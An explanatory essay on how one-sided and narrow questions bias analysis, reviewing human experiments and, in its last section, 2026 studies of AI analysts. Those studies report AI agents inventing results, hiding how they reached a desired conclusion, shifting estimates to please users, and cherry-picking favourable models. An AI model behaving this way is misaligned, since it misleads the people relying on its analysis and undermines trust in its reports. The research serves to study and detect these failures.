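Suppose a warehouse stocks 1,000 products and 50 of them regularly arrive broken. The manager thinks these are the 50 products packed in a new type of box. In fact, 30 of the products in the new box arrive broken, along with 20 in other boxes. If the manager checks a product in the new box, there is a 20 in 50 chance (40%) that it contradicts the theory. If the manager checks a product in any other box, the chance is 20 in 950 (about 2%), because the 20 exceptions are spread among far more products.

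If a share t of cases has the property of interest and the hypothesis picks out about the same share, a positive test is (1 − t)/t times as likely as a negative test to expose a mistake. For the warehouse, t is 0.05, so a positive test is 19 times as likely to do so. Positive tests have the advantage whenever t is below one half, and people mostly ask about fairly rare things, such as faults, frauds and diseases.

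Wason's rule also fit only a fairly small share of sets. Three numbers picked at random from a wide range have a one in six chance of being in increasing order. The students' hypothesis, "goes up by two", was much too narrow because it covers almost no sets. Four sets picked at random would have had a slightly better than even chance of including one that fit the rule but not the hypothesis. An analyst whose theory explains only a small part of what happened, such as a price rise that affected 2% of the customers who left, should therefore look beyond the cases that fit the theory.

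How harmful each mistake would be also matters. Klayman and Ha give the example of a personnel director who worries mainly about hiring incompetent people and so should follow up on those who seemed competent. With a dangerous infectious disease, missing a case is worse than a false alarm, so doctors should recheck people who tested negative.

The warehouse theory allowed no exceptions, so one unbroken product in a new box contradicted it. Most business beliefs are about tendencies, so the analyst has to compare rates. One failed television campaign doesn't prove that television is a poor choice. People aren't very good at comparing rates, even with the figures in front of them. Klayman and Ha reviewed experiments on questions such as whether seeding clouds brings rain. Participants gave the most weight to days with both seeding and rain, and the least to days with neither, which correspond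 to the warm shuttle flights without damage.

Giving the opposite result a name seems to help. In a version of the 2-4-6 task that Klayman and Ha describe, the experimenter called every set of numbers either "DAX" or "MED" instead of answering yes or no. DAX meant increasing order, and MED meant everything else. Participants tried to find the rules for both and did much better, although they were still running positive tests. A company that asks "What do customers who leave have in common?" could also ask what customers who stay have in common.

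### Questions that supply their own answer

When data come from a person, a one-sided question can also change the data. Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, asked 58 women at the University of Minnesota to prepare an interview with a stranger. Half were told to find out whether the stranger was an extravert, and half whether she was an introvert. Each woman chose 12 questions from a list of 26. Some questions suited an extravert, such as how she would liven up a party, and others suited an introvert, such as what she disliked about loud parties. The women strongly favoured questions that matched the type they were looking for. The test statistics imply an effect size (Cohen's d) of about 1.5.

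In a second experiment, 40 women used the questions they had chosen to interview 40 others. Twelve judges then heard recordings of the answers without the questions. They found the interviewees more confident, poised and energetic when the interviewer had been looking for an extravert. Snyder and Swann had assigned the interviewers' task at random, so the interviewers had produced some of the evidence themselves.

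Giving the women better information or an incentive didn't help. Some learned that 23 of the 30 members of the stranger's sorority were extraverts, and others that only 7 were. They understood what this implied about the stranger but chose much the same questions. Another 30 women competed for a $25 prize for the most revealing set of questions. Their choices were just as one-sided, and only two planned to ask equal numbers of extravert and introvert questions.

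Later researchers pointed out that the list was partly to blame. Asking someone how she would liven up a party assumes that she would try. Introverts and extraverts give similar answers, so their answers don't distinguish them. In *Confirmatory Search Strategies in Social Interaction*, Swann and Giuliano (1987) had 49 students write their own questions instead, five for each of two traits. The table shows the average number of questions about the tested trait and about its opposite. It excludes questions that invited both answers or neither.

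| Trait the students were testing for | Questions about that trait | Questions about the opposite trait |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Submissiveness | 1.04 | 2.40 |
| Extraversion | 3.52 | 0.52 |
| Introversion | 0.83 | 2.25 |

Swann and Giuliano concluded that people search for confirmation without any prompting. The hypothesis shifted the balance of questions in each case, but students testing for submissiveness or introversion still asked more than twice as many questions about the opposite trait. They may have thought those questions would tell them more, or found dominance and extraversion easier to ask about. The students also worded their questions more mildly, asking whether the person would be inclined to liven things up, which leaves room for a "no".

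People ask leading questions when they already feel sure. In another experiment, Swann and Giuliano told some students that a personality test had shown the stranger to be an extravert or an introvert, and that the test was extremely accurate. They told others that the test was wrong almost as often as it was right. The confident students chose an average of 4.7 confirming questions out of 8, and preferred ones that assumed the stranger had the trait. The doubtful students chose 3.9, about half. If this carries over to the office, a manager who asks "Why did the price rise drive customers away?" is probably already sure that it did.

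A one-sided question can also seem like the most informative one to ask. Swann and Giuliano had 56 students rate how much they would learn from the answers to six questions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Students who were thinking about extraverts rated the extravert questions 4.18 on average and the introvert questions 3.72. Students who were thinking about introverts rated the extravert questions 3.63 and the introvert questions 4.13. People who see one-sided questions this way have no reason to think they are avoiding evidence.

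Mild wording doesn't remove the problem entirely, because people tend to say yes. Swann and Giuliano cite an experiment in which people answered "yes" to 82% of mild questions about extravert behaviour and 74% of those about introvert behaviour. Large sets of records pose a similar problem. At almost any big company, the answer to "Did any customers complain about the price?" will be yes, whatever the real reason customers are leaving.

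A leading question may influence people who never see the answer. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, argue that listeners assume the questioner has grounds for asking it and treat the question as evidence. Colleagues who hear a manager ask why a price rise drove customers away may therefore believe that it did.

### Search terms that lean one way

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) studied the same tendency in people using search engines. In their first study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics and wrote search terms they would use to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned, for example towards the health risks or the health benefits of caffeine.

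Most of the search terms were neutral. The share that leaned one way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. On every topic, terms tended to lean toward people's prior beliefs, but the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.24, so beliefs accounted for less than 6% of the variation in the lean. The correlation was 0.34 among 713 other people who each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about.

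Leung and Urminsky tested how one-sided searches affect beliefs. They randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and then rate their opinions. In a later study, other participants read a reply to one of these terms from ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, an early model. The table combines the results, and its last two columns show how far apart the groups with opposite terms ended up, measured by Cohen's d.

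| Topic | Terms that leaned one way | Correlation with prior belief | Gap after Google search | Gap after ChatGPT reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health effects of caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | 0.1 (as printed) |
| Future petrol prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Economic effects of coronavirus | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | Not tested |
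| Effects of bitcoin on society | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | Not tested |

Because participants received their search terms at random, the gaps must come from the searches. To test whether the term alone could sway people, Leung and Urminsky also showed 251 people identical, balanced results on caffeine and varied only the search term that had supposedly produced them. Beliefs did not differ, so the content of the results must have caused the gaps.

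The ChatGPT figure for caffeine is probably a misprint. Each of the 774 participants saw one of eight replies, so the caffeine comparison includes only about 190 people. In a group that size, a d of 0.1 or more would appear by chance about half the time, yet the paper reports a probability of less than one in 1,000. A probability that low would need a d of about 0.5, similar to the other topics. The ChatGPT replies shifted people's views even though they acknowledged the opposing view.

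Another printed effect size is much too large. In this study, 674 people named a food or drink and typed their own search into what they thought was a new search engine. The engine ignored what they typed and showed Google results for either the health benefits or the health risks of that item. People who saw the benefits rated its healthiness 4.30 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw the risks. The paper reports a d of 1.97, but with this many people the test statistic (a t of 4.51) implies a d of about 0.35. Dividing the difference of 0.68 by 1.97 also gives 0.35, so the printed number is probably the standard deviation of the ratings rather than d. The effect is real but small to moderate.

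Only 8% of participants in the study where people picked a food or drink, and 11% in the study with the fake engine, said they had written their search term to confirm what they believed. Others may have done so without admitting or realizing it. Leaving out those who admitted it barely changed the results, which fits the idea that people can ask one-sided questions while honestly trying to learn.

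These experiments show what happens when everyone uses a one-sided term, but most people don't use one. Leung and Urminsky's fourth study better reflects ordinary use. They asked 751 people for their beliefs about caffeine and for a search term. Half then searched with their own term, and half with "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each additional point of prior belief was associated with 0.64 more points of belief after the search for people using their own term, and 0.55 for those using the balanced term. The direction of people's own terms explained only 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%. So people mostly kept their beliefs for other reasons, such as already knowing something about caffeine.

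Even the difference between 0.64 and 0.55 is uncertain. The paper reports a statistically significant difference of 0.14, but the printed figures differ by only 0.09, which could easily be due to chance.

A single search can affect a decision. Leung and Urminsky had 346 students in the Netherlands search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then choose an energy drink to take home. The caffeinated drink was chosen over the decaffeinated one by 52% of those who had searched for benefits and 36% of those who had searched for risks. Students probably didn't feel strongly about which drink they took, so the effect may be smaller when more is at stake or when people know the subject well.

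Search engines don't always give one-sided results. In *Confirmation bias in search*, Tom Stafford asked Google whether Sheffield was an unsafe city, and the answer was that it was the most dangerous major city in South Yorkshire, although it is the only major city there. When he asked whether it was safe, the answer was that it was among the safest major cities in the UK. He posted this online, and people who tried the same searches told him they saw no difference. Stafford realised that he had stopped after one example because it was what he expected. Later searches on politics and vaccination gave him some one-sided answers, but nobody has worked out which topics and wordings produce them.

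A database can filter results more strictly than a search engine. An article about the benefits of caffeine may mention insomnia, but a query for "shops where sales rose after the refit" returns no shops where they fell. Leung and Urminsky had more success broadening search results than prompting users to think again, but someone who types that query would have to ask for the other shops to see them.

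### Choosing evidence whose side is known

Most of these participants didn't know that their questions were one-sided. Research on selective exposure covers cases where people can see in advance which side the evidence supports. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies in which people chose between information that supported their attitudes, beliefs or behaviour and information that challenged them. People preferred the supportive information, with a small-to-moderate effect (Cohen's d = 0.36).

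People's preference for information that supports their beliefs was weaker when an issue had little to do with their values. It reversed when the challenging information was useful for something they were trying to do. For example, a manager who has to defend a project to a sceptical board has a good reason to read the bad reviews first. But the manager can do so only if they can see that bad reviews exist, and a report on the question "Which customers liked the new service?" would leave them out.

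### What people miss with a hypothesis in mind

An analyst testing one idea can also overlook something else in the same data. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, gave students an invented dataset with the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took on one day. Some students received three hypotheses to test, for example that women who walked more had a lower body mass index, and also had to report anything else they could conclude. Other students were asked only what they concluded from the data.

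In Yanai and Lercher's experiment, students who plotted steps against body mass index would see a picture of a gorilla waving. Students without a hypothesis found it more often, with an odds ratio of 4.8. An odds ratio exaggerates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common, so Yanai and Lercher's description of these students as almost five times more likely to find the gorilla may be too strong. If a quarter of the students with hypotheses had found it, an odds ratio of 4.8 would mean that 62% of the others did, about two and a half times the share. With only 33 students in the analysis, the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

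The students with hypotheses could calculate everything they needed without drawing a plot, and many never drew one. They hadn't chosen the hypotheses, and nothing suggests that they cared whether these were true. So the experiment may be better evidence that people stop when they have finished a task than that beliefs keep them from looking further.

In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) objected that nobody can explore data without a hypothesis, because someone has to decide what to measure and which variables to plot, and each decision reflects a guess about what matters. They also argued that a gorilla has no more to do with health data than a gorilla-shaped cloud does with the weather. Unlike a gorilla, which everyone recognises at once, a real discovery usually makes sense only to someone who already has a theory.

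Felin and colleagues are right that the students who had no set hypothesis still had expectations. Even the question "What do you conclude?" came with two variables that Yanai and Lercher had picked. But the gorilla matters more than they allow. It proves that someone made the data up, and a student who missed it might go on to report a link between walking and weight that doesn't exist. Real datasets contain other signs of trouble, such as hundreds of identical entries or a month with no sales, and someone with no theory about them can spot them in a plot.

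Yanai and Lercher (2021) replied that analysts often benefit from looking at a rich dataset with an open mind, whether or not they also test a hypothesis. A business analyst can usually do both with little effort by plotting the data before calculating the figure the boss asked for.

Expectations can also affect how people read a plot. In *Novel predictions arise from contradictions*, Yanai and Lercher asked 171 computer science students whether they expected wealth and happiness to go together, then showed them all the same invented data. In the data, richer people were less happy overall but happier within each age group, a reversal like the one in the Berkeley admissions figures. The students then had to say whether the data suggested that wealth leads to happiness.

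Of the 119 students who had expected a positive link, 42 (35%) said yes, compared with 7 (13%) of the 52 who had expected a negative one. Most students in both groups gave the answer that matched the overall trend, including 77 who had expected a positive link. Yanai and Lercher did not assign the expectations at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they looked at the colours that marked the age groups.

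## How options and explanations are left out

People can ask too narrow a question even when they have no favourite theory. "Should we open the clinic on Saturdays?" doesn't favour yes or no, but it leaves out everything else the clinic could do with the money. Someone who asks "Which promotion works best?" may be open to any promotion but has assumed that a promotion is the remedy. The answer rarely reveals these omissions, because a database has no rows for an option nobody has tried.

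### Questions that presume the remedy

McKinsey Quarterly describes an international online retailer whose average order value was falling. Its marketing executives asked the analysts which promotions would raise it fastest, and based on the answers the company tested advertising, bundled discounts, price cuts and upselling. Order values jumped for a while, but customer engagement and profit margins kept falling. Six months later, surveys showed that customers were losing trust in product quality and delivery reliability. The extra orders had made both problems worse by straining manufacturing and the supply chain.

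The analysts may have ranked the promotions correctly. McKinsey Quarterly says the executives should have asked what they needed to do to rebuild trust, but they could hardly have asked that before they knew trust was the problem. They could have asked "What changed for the customers who now spend less?" from the start. McKinsey Quarterly calls the mistake a framing effect, although the better question isn't just a rewording of the old one, because it needs different data. The article doesn't name the firm or give any figures, so the case illustrates the mistake but doesn't show how much damage the question did.

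*Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) describes a similar case at a state agency in Ohio. Its director saw a growing backlog of appeals over social security benefits and looked for a faster way to handle them. Staff began to process similar claims in groups, but the backlog grew until a claim took a year. The director then discovered by chance that a loophole in the law had made it easier to qualify, and the legislature closed it. The director had asked how to handle claims faster without first asking why so many were arriving.

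### The other uses of the money

The opportunity cost of a choice is what people give up by making it, such as the other things they could have bought. In *Opportunity Cost Neglect* (2009), Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues tested whether shoppers think of this unprompted. They asked 150 students whether they would buy a DVD for $14.99. When the alternative was "not buy", 75% said they would buy it. When the alternative was to keep the $14.99 for other purchases, 55% did. The second wording added no information, since anyone who doesn't buy the DVD keeps the money.

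The table shows the share who spent less, either by declining the DVD or by choosing the cheaper of two products.

| Choice | People | Without a reminder | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVD | 150 | 25% | 45% |
| Two iPods, $299 or $399 (buyers only) | 94 | 37% | 73% |
| Two mugs, bought with real money | 88 | 40% | 60% |
| Two stereos, $700 or $1,000 | 110, in three groups | 59% | 82% |

The third stereo group read that they could "spend $300 more" on the better model, and 51% chose the cheaper one. Drawing attention to the price difference was therefore not enough; people had to think of the $300 as money left over. (In the versions printed in the paper, the reminder group also saw the expensive stereo first, which might have contributed.)

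Thinking harder about the two stereos didn't help either. In another experiment, some students listed each stereo's advantages and disadvantages before choosing, and the reminder affected them about as much as it affected the others. Only 13% of those who weren't reminded mentioned another use for the money. An analyst who compares two software packages in detail may likewise never ask whether the firm needs either.

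The usual effect is much smaller. Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *Opportunity cost neglect*, combined 39 experiments with about 12,000 people and found an average effect (Cohen's d) of 0.22, or 0.16 without the 2009 experiments. An effect of 0.16 would shift an even split to about 57% against 43%. Nearly all the choices were hypothetical. But a small response to a reminder doesn't prove that people had already considered the alternatives, since even among Frederick and colleagues' students who read that the cheaper stereo would leave them $300 in cash, only 30% mentioned other purchases.

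People seem to neglect alternatives when spending public money too. In *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, Persson and Tinghög (2020) asked 957 people, a mix of the Swedish public and international experts on setting health care priorities, to act as policymakers and decide whether to invest in a health programme. Those reminded that the money could go to other programmes were six to ten percentage points less likely to invest. Maguire and colleagues report that an unpublished experiment on more specific health care decisions found no such effect, while one on criminal punishment found quite a large one.

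Suppose a council asks, "Would balance classes reduce falls among older residents?" The data suggest that spending £200,000 on classes would prevent 40 falls, so the answer is yes. If spending the same amount on handrails would prevent 100, the answer is still yes, but the council should buy handrails. To learn this, it has to ask how many falls each option would prevent for the same money.

### Objectives people forget they have

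An analyst can also leave out something the decision maker cares about. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to write down everything that mattered to them in an important decision of their own. The students then ticked the relevant items on a longer list and marked the ones they had already written down. In two studies, they had already made the decision, which was where to do their MBA. In the third, they were still choosing a summer internship.

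| Decision | People | Relevant objectives | Listed unaided | Recognised only on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme, full-time students | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| MBA programme, executives | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In each study, people missed slightly more than half of their relevant objectives. The internship group did no better than the others, even though it had a week to think and a reminder halfway through.

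Ratings suggest that people do forget objectives that matter to them, although they may also tick anything on a list that sounds sensible, which would exaggerate how much they had forgotten. On a scale from 1 to 9, the internship group rated the objectives they had missed 6.8 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed and 2.9 for one that Bond and colleagues had made up as a check. Among the executives, 35% had failed to list the objective they later ranked first.

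Keeney also interviewed 12 leaders of Seagate Software, a new company formed from about a dozen acquired firms. Together they named 39 specific objectives, but each named only 14 on average (36%), even after being given a written summary of their interview to add to. The group agreed that the combined list described what the company wanted, although individual leaders might not have selected all 39.

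Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that forgetting objectives led to worse decisions. Some omissions must be harmless. If every internship on offer pays about the same, a student who forgets to consider pay will probably make the same choice as one who remembers.

When people forget an objective, the data they ask for lacks a column for it. A bank that has to close ten branches might ask, "Which branches make the least profit?" The bank does want profit, but it may also want to avoid leaving a town without a branch, and a ranking by profit doesn't show which closures would do that. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (2010), a later paper by the same researchers, found that people listed more objectives when prompted with the names of categories, or when someone challenged them to do better and warned that important items were missing.

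### Explanations that are not on the list

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied the effect of leaving out branches, using a tree of reasons why a car won't start. They give the details in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures were due to each cause. One group saw six causes and "all other problems", while another saw only three of the six. Both groups read instructions warning that the list was probably incomplete.

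| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | Three causes removed (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39.0% | Not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

The students who saw the shorter tree should have added the three missing causes to "all other problems", bringing it to 46.8%. They gave it 14.0% and spread most of the rest over the causes they could see. A third group, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, gave "all other problems" 22.7% when it should have given 61.1%.

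Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience made the same mistake. Those who saw the shorter tree gave "all other problems" 21.5%, when the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, but the mechanics did a little better than students who saw the same tree. They moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with 16% for the students. This difference is rough because the two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics.

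Some students may have assumed that whoever drew the tree had included the main causes, which is a reasonable guess about an expert's diagram but a poor one about a menu on a dashboard. For example, a company's cancellation form might offer "too expensive", "missing features" and "other". A manager who asks "What share of customers leave because of price?" may then get a high figure partly because the form doesn't list late deliveries. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two, so a form that offered both "too expensive" and "found a cheaper competitor" might make price look even more important.

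### One option or several

Nutt spent two decades studying how organisations make decisions. *Surprising but true* covers 356 decisions by medium to large organisations in the United States and Canada, about matters such as new products, equipment and staffing. Nutt interviewed key participants, including the person responsible, and followed each decision for two years to see whether the organisation put it to use. About half of the decisions failed.

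In 37% of cases, managers started from a ready-made idea and tried to make it work. Organisations fully adopted 42% of these solutions. In another 30% of cases, managers set an objective and left open how to reach it, and organisations fully adopted 58% of the resulting solutions. One company that started from an idea agreed to develop a part for a solar heat pump. It spent eight years looking for a suitable material and never considered other efficient ways to heat homes or a design without that part. The chief executive gave up only when energy prices fell.

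Later writers often quote a more direct comparison. *How more options can help make better decisions faster*, a business blog post, says Nutt found that 71% of leadership teams considered only one option. It says their decisions failed 52% of the time, compared with 32% for teams that considered several. Biney, DesArmier and colleagues, who tried to explain Nutt's findings mathematically, also write that most companies considered one alternative and that about half of those decisions failed. The blog post's percentages are second-hand, so they are less reliable than Nutt's own.

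Even if the percentages are right, the comparison does not show cause and effect, because Nutt observed managers and did not assign some of them to consider more options. A manager under pressure from a board may look at only one option and also rush the implementation, and the rush could cause the failure. A company with plenty of staff may be better at both comparing options and carrying them out. The distortion could also go the other way, if managers consider only one option when the right choice is obvious. Nutt's main measure of success is also a problem, because a bad accounting system counts as a success if the company keeps using it.

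### What a wider question costs

The search for alternatives can go on indefinitely. Frederick and colleagues describe a man who ate a $3 truffle and then tried to work out whether it had been worth the money. He considered six chocolate bars, a better glass of wine, saving for a bigger apartment and cancelling his satellite television, and concluded that he didn't know. They also point out that people rarely regret buying the better, more expensive product, so a reminder that makes people spend less doesn't necessarily make them choose better.

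Considering more explanations also produces more false alarms. Suppose an analyst tests 20 unrelated explanations for a fall in sales, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each. If none of the 20 matters, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to. The analyst can deal with this by checking any promising explanation against new data, but that takes more time.

A rough way to decide whether to look further is to multiply the chance that another option is better by how much better it would be, and compare the result with the cost of looking. If a retailer thinks there is a 10% chance that something other than a promotion would be worth £100,000 more, looking for it is worth up to £10,000. Phoning a few dozen customers who have cut their spending would cost far less. The same calls would not be worth making before choosing between two £500 advertisements.

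A narrow question is also the right one when someone has already settled the wider one for good reasons. If the law requires a clinic to open on Saturdays, its manager only needs to know which hours would suit most patients. When a website goes down, the engineers should find out which server failed before anyone asks whether the company has the right kind of website.

Managers tend to overestimate how urgent their decisions are. Nutt found that they favoured speed even when there was no real time pressure. In Ohio State University's account of another of his studies, Nutt concedes that the best tactics take time but argues that poor decisions take more in the long run.

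## What AI systems do with a biased question

Executives who want to know which promotion works best can now ask a language model instead of an analyst. The model may answer the question as asked and rank the promotions. It may correct the question, for example by pointing out that a ranking won't explain why orders are falling. Or it may lean further towards the answer the question implies by picking the measure, period or customer group that makes promotions look most effective. Researchers tested all three possibilities in 2026.

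### Answering the question as posed

Models often build what a request literally describes, even when the decision needs something else. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts risk in child welfare, health care and employment. In the child-welfare task, a county agency wanted to predict which children would be reported to its hotline again, to help decide which calls to investigate. But families the agency had investigated also received help, such as counselling and home visits, so the records understate the risk those children would have faced without that help.

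Suppose 100 children have similar histories. The agency investigated 80 of them and received new reports on 8. It did not investigate the other 20 and received new reports on 10. A model trained on all 100 would estimate the risk of another report at 18%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the risk without an investigation is 50%, which is the figure the agency needs. The agency can get this figure by training the model only on children whose cases it did not investigate.

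Without guidance, none of the six models tested in August 2026 did this for child welfare or health care. Five newer models tested in September did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health care responses. For employment, the older models did so in 20% of responses and the newer ones in 78%. When the request spelled out the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, nearly every response was right. The newer models usually answered correctly when given only a plain description of how past decisions had affected the outcomes.

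Responses sometimes mentioned the problem without fixing it. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses, the explanation acknowledged that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code did not account for this. One response from GPT-6 Astra described its predictions as risk under past screening practices, not risk without services. Staff who receive only a ranked list of children would not see that warning.

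### A stated expectation and a request to confirm

A user can lean towards an answer by expecting it or by asking the system to find support for it. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) compared the two in 4,946 runs with AI agents, which write and run code over many steps without supervision. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and an exact quantity to estimate, and had to decide whether the data supported the hypothesis. The hypotheses were that football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, that AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and that people who watch more television news have policy views more closely tied to their ideology.

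The agents worked under five sets of instructions. A separate AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then checked the full record of each run for serious faults, such as invented results.

| Instructions to the agent | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|
| Analyse the data rigorously | 23% |
| The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| The hypothesis is true, but follow sound practice | 22% |
| Search widely and present the most supportive analysis you can defend | 53% |
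| The same, but reach the goal by any means and don't mention it in the report | 57% |

The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between agents told that it was probably false and agents given the last set of instructions, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for programming. The difference between agents told that the hypothesis was false and those told it was true was modest. Excluding the runs that failed the audit narrowed the larger gaps but did not close them.

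The gaps of 34 to 66 points are closer to the largest effect that instructions can have than to the effect of an ordinary leading question, because few managers would ask for an exhaustive search and tell the system to hide it. Agents with neutral instructions also disagreed with one another. On television news, even the runs that passed the audit produced estimates ranging from negative to positive, because the agents adjusted for different factors and combined survey years differently.

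In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI invented data on prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged. The prompt was a request that a manager might well make. It began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger", "I want to show that hospitals raise prices post merger", or a version asking to show that they did not. Including a second dataset with the same numbers relabelled as shop revenue, the test produced 2,160 responses.

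Allen and Peterson knew the right answer because they had built it into the data. Prices eventually rose by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and did not rise in the other three departments. The average increase was about 8.3% for the affected departments and 4.2% for all six. Because prices rose gradually, a competent analysis that averaged all the months after the merger would find an increase of only about 2%. An analyst who wanted a large or small effect could choose among several defensible figures.

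Requests to show a rise tended to increase the estimates, and requests to show no rise moved them towards zero. The second effect was especially strong for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Allen and Peterson plot the shift for each model without printing the figures. They measure it relative to the model's estimate after the neutral question, so a fall from 2% to 0.5% after the request to show no rise would be a loss of 75%. The models that were most accurate on the neutral question tended to lose the most, and newer models were more accurate and more easily swayed by the request.

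Language models often agree with what a user believes or wants, a tendency called sycophancy. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that recognises several valid methods, and can tell which result the user hopes for, has more ways to produce that result. Their scoring may explain part of the pattern, though. They counted a conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero, so a model could calculate 2% every time, call it insignificant when asked to show no rise, and be scored as if its estimate had fallen to zero. A weak model can also look stable because it repeats the same crude calculation.

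A biased request occasionally led to a better method. Very few responses allowed for the gradual rise in prices, and most of those came from the strongest models when they were asked to show an increase. Doing so was correct, but it also made the effect larger. A user who asked for the opposite result would have been less likely to see that analysis.

Allen and Peterson recommend asking a model the same question in neutral, confirming and disconfirming forms. If the estimate changes, something other than the data is affecting it.

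### Many rounds of search

A stated belief can have a large effect if the agent has many chances to act on it. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave opposing beliefs to agents running on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. One paragraph stated the belief, for example that immigration weakens support for the welfare state. The researchers also told the agents to analyse the data rigorously and did not ask for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, could see all its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 models to report.

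In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs produced nearly identical results on all four questions, which covered immigration, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Their results diverged over the following rounds, and diverged further when the agents chose what to report. On immigration, the final gap was about 70% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who used the same data.

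The agents' notes show how this happened. Agents on both sides found early on that immigration was associated with slightly lower support for welfare. An agent with the anti-immigration belief accepted this as a finding. An agent with the pro-immigration belief attributed it to differences between countries and decided to adjust for them. Both reactions are reasonable, but an agent that looks for faults only in results that contradict its belief will end up with more results that support it.

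The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Analyses that used the number of immigrants already living in a country usually found a negative effect, while those that used new arrivals were much more likely to find a positive one. The odds that an agent used new arrivals were 2.2 times as high with the pro-immigration belief as with the anti-immigration one. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real connection between immigration and attitudes, the two groups of agents still disagreed, but the gap was less than half as large.

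An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports. In a sample of 40, at least two of three human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field found none in 31. But the reviewers saw only a summary of the final analysis, not the other 99 models, so they couldn't tell that the agent had picked a favourable one. The human reviewers also agreed only weakly with one another, so passing their review is limited evidence of quality.

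Bertran and colleagues found a more modest effect than Miao and colleagues did. This fits the idea that repeated search magnifies a belief, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. Bertran and colleagues used older models and general statements of doubt or confidence, while Miao and colleagues paraphrased real positions from each debate. Bertran and colleagues' agents could also revise their work, but they did not have to complete ten rounds. The best evidence for the role of search is therefore that the gap grew within Miao and colleagues' own runs.

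With a record of the search, readers can see how unusual a reported result is. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration data that passed AI review, from agents with positive, negative or no stated beliefs. About 71% found a negative effect. Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value", which is roughly the share of such analyses with a result at least as extreme as the reported one. A low value may mean that someone picked the result from the edge of the range. The analyses cost about $100 in total to produce, but the m-value depends on which agents and instructions were used.

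### A wrong guess in the question

A system that has to find its own evidence can go wrong after a single hint. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents questions about fictional people and events, each with a small set of short documents to search. In some questions, the user guessed the wrong person, admitted to being unsure and asked the agent to check. The agent could search or open documents up to eight times in total before answering.

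The table compares how each model did on about 200 questions with and without the wrong guess. Figures are in percentage points, and a negative figure means a slight improvement. Only the drops for the first six models were large enough to rule out chance.

| Model | Drop in accuracy | Drop in searches that found opposing evidence | Drop in agents that opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
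| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to find the evidence against the guess. Luna often put the guessed name in its keyword searches, which skewed the results toward documents that mention that name. The experiment can't show whether Luna was looking for support or just repeating the user's words.

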